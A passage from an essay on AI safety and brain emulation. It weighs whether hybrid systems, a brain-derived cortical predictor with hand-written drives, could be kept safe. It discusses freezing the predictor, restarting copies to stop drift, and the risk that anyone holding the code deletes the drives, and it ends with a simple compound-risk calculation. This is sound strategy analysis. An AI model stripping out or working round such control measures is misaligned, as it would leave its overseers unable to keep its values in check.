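Steven Byrnes, commenting on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, gives a reason to expect ability to arrive first. On his theory, the cortex has one fairly uniform learning algorithm for researchers to work out, but the steering subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise only about ten more of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years at that rate.

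The hybrid's designers accept this order and write a substitute for the part that comes late. They are better off than a team whose emulation is missing something nobody has noticed. But they know only which brain regions they have left out, not everything those regions do. They might write drives for compassion and curiosity but overlook dread. The patients who kept their moral knowledge after brain damage but stopped acting on it show how serious such an omission could be.

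Mineault and colleagues propose copying only beneficial properties, which makes an incomplete copy an advantage, at least for properties that researchers can test separately, such as robust vision. Kindness may depend on many processes at once. To use invented numbers, suppose a team has a 90% chance of getting each feature right and the errors are independent. If kindness required 20 separate features, the team would have a 12% chance of getting them all right, compared with 59% for a useful skill that required five. A team that is good at copying each feature could therefore still build a system that is capable but not kind.

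### Freezing the cortical predictor

Engineers could prevent the predictor from drifting by freezing its parameters before the hybrid starts work. The hospital robot would then keep predicting that 30% of quiet patients are in pain, no matter how many call lights stayed off.

An emulation with fixed synapses loses the ability to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer. Davidad has said that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to form memories. The dialogue compares them to H.M., a patient who couldn't form new memories.

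One commenter on the dialogue guessed that a mathematics olympiad gold medallist, uploaded at the door of the exam room with all learning switched off, would still do well. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring out during the preceding months of study. On this view, an upload of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would know a great deal of string theory but couldn't write groundbreaking new papers.

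A frozen hybrid might therefore make a good nurse but a poor scientist. Freezing may be less limiting than it seemed in 2023, when the commenters were comparing uploads with GPT-4. Language models have become much more capable since then, even though their parameters normally stay fixed while people use them. They can also keep notes during a long task, but notes can drift too. A frozen robot that wrote "quiet patients are fine" every evening and read it every morning would make the same mistake even though its parameters hadn't changed.

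Restarting the system regularly and deleting its notes would prevent that. Commenters on the 2026 post discussed a similar scheme, in which many short-lived copies of a person divide up a large problem and pass their results on. They asked how long each copy would have to last for the group to avert an AI catastrophe within five years. The post's author thought that copies lasting 30 seconds couldn't tell good work from bad, and doubted that 30 minutes would be enough. The author found five or ten hours somewhat plausible and thought a month would probably do.

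These are guesses, but they suggest that a frozen emulation might stop resembling a person long before it had time to do anything important. A hybrid's engineers could keep it useful for longer by adding more conventional AI, but that would make it less human.

### Would the research help other people build dangerous AI?

Finally, the post argues that people with no interest in copying a person could still use the research, since AI companies are good at turning partial discoveries into stronger systems. While a careful team worked its way up from a mouse brain to a human one, someone else could enlarge the mouse emulation's cortex many times and train it for whatever they wanted. One commenter thought that even a chimpanzee emulation that somehow became superintelligent would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model. The author replied that this missed the point, because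 others could use the parts for something unsafe before anyone had built a safe system. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* (2022) likewise lists the use of emulation technology for less safe kinds of AI among the reasons for caution.

Hybrids are especially exposed to this kind of misuse because their drives are separate from their knowledge. This separation lets engineers correct a drive without retraining the predictor, but it would also let anyone with a copy of the code delete the drive. Selective copying wouldn't help much, since robust vision is useful in weapons as well as in nursing robots.

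A cortical predictor is only worth taking if it can do something that existing AI can't. Byrnes argues that dangerous new capabilities depend on how a brain figures out something new rather than on what it already knows, because language models are already excellent at applying existing knowledge. By that standard, a network trained on scans of people watching films should worry us much less than Flourish's search for the brain's core algorithm. The post directs its argument about spillover at attempts to copy people, but the argument seems to count more heavily against research on the from-scratch design, which needs that algorithm. If brain recordings turn out to make AI much more capable, as some supporters of hybrids hope, the risk from publishing them would grow too.

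*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed modestly to AI and the money would be a small part of neuroscience funding. The estimate is rough, and an average can hide a small chance of a breakthrough with a much larger effect. Still, it suggests that the risk of speeding up AGI is a weak reason to oppose an emulation project of ordinary size.

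Byrnes agrees with the post that a project to emulate a whole human being would probably produce dangerous abilities before it succeeded. But he thinks some brain research would reduce the overall risk, and he is particularly keen on connectomics. A complete wiring map would help researchers decide which groups of neurons in the steering subsystem to study first. It wouldn't identify the source of compassion by itself, but Byrnes has some ideas about what to look for. There are already tens of thousands of papers on the cortex, so he expects the map to add little to what AI developers could learn about it. The map would also show the cortex only at a single moment, which wouldn't reveal how it learns.

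Byrnes supports the research partly because companies don't need a good reward function to build an AGI, so they may never find one unless someone makes a special effort. The post's author is unconvinced, because a human connectome would include the cortex, and publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier to build. The author also suspects that research which stays safely away from the workings of intelligence will fail to explain what values are. Much of their disagreement is about how much time to give up for progress on alignment. Byrnes would accept a small chance of bringing AGI closer, while the author cares much more about delaying it.

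If Byrnes is right, people who want a safe hybrid should study the drives before they improve the cortical predictor. Current recording projects mostly start with the cortex, because their instruments record it best. The connectome he discusses wouldn't be ready soon. He mentions 2040 for a basic human one, or 2050 or later if money is short or the methods prove difficult.

Even a safe hybrid would not be the last AI anyone built. Bostrom makes this point about emulations, which he expects more powerful AI to follow. If the first system brings a probability p₁ of disaster, and the next brings p₂ provided the world survives the first, the total risk is

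p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

Suppose building a from-scratch AGI straight away carries a 20% risk, and building a hybrid first carries a 10% risk of its own. Building the hybrid first is worthwhile only if it cuts the later risk from the AGI, p₂, from 20% to below about 11%, so that the total risk, 0.1 + 0.9p₂, is less than 0.2.

Bostrom suggests that emulations might achieve such a reduction if they cooperated and ran 100,000 times faster than people, because they could then do 50,000 years' worth of thinking about AI safety during a six-month lead over their competitors. According to the 2026 memo on emulation, even ten times human speed is unlikely with current hardware. A cortical predictor is an ordinary neural network and could run much faster than a detailed emulation, but a hybrid would also have to make new discoveries. That would be hardest for a hybrid that its engineers had frozen to keep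 it safe.
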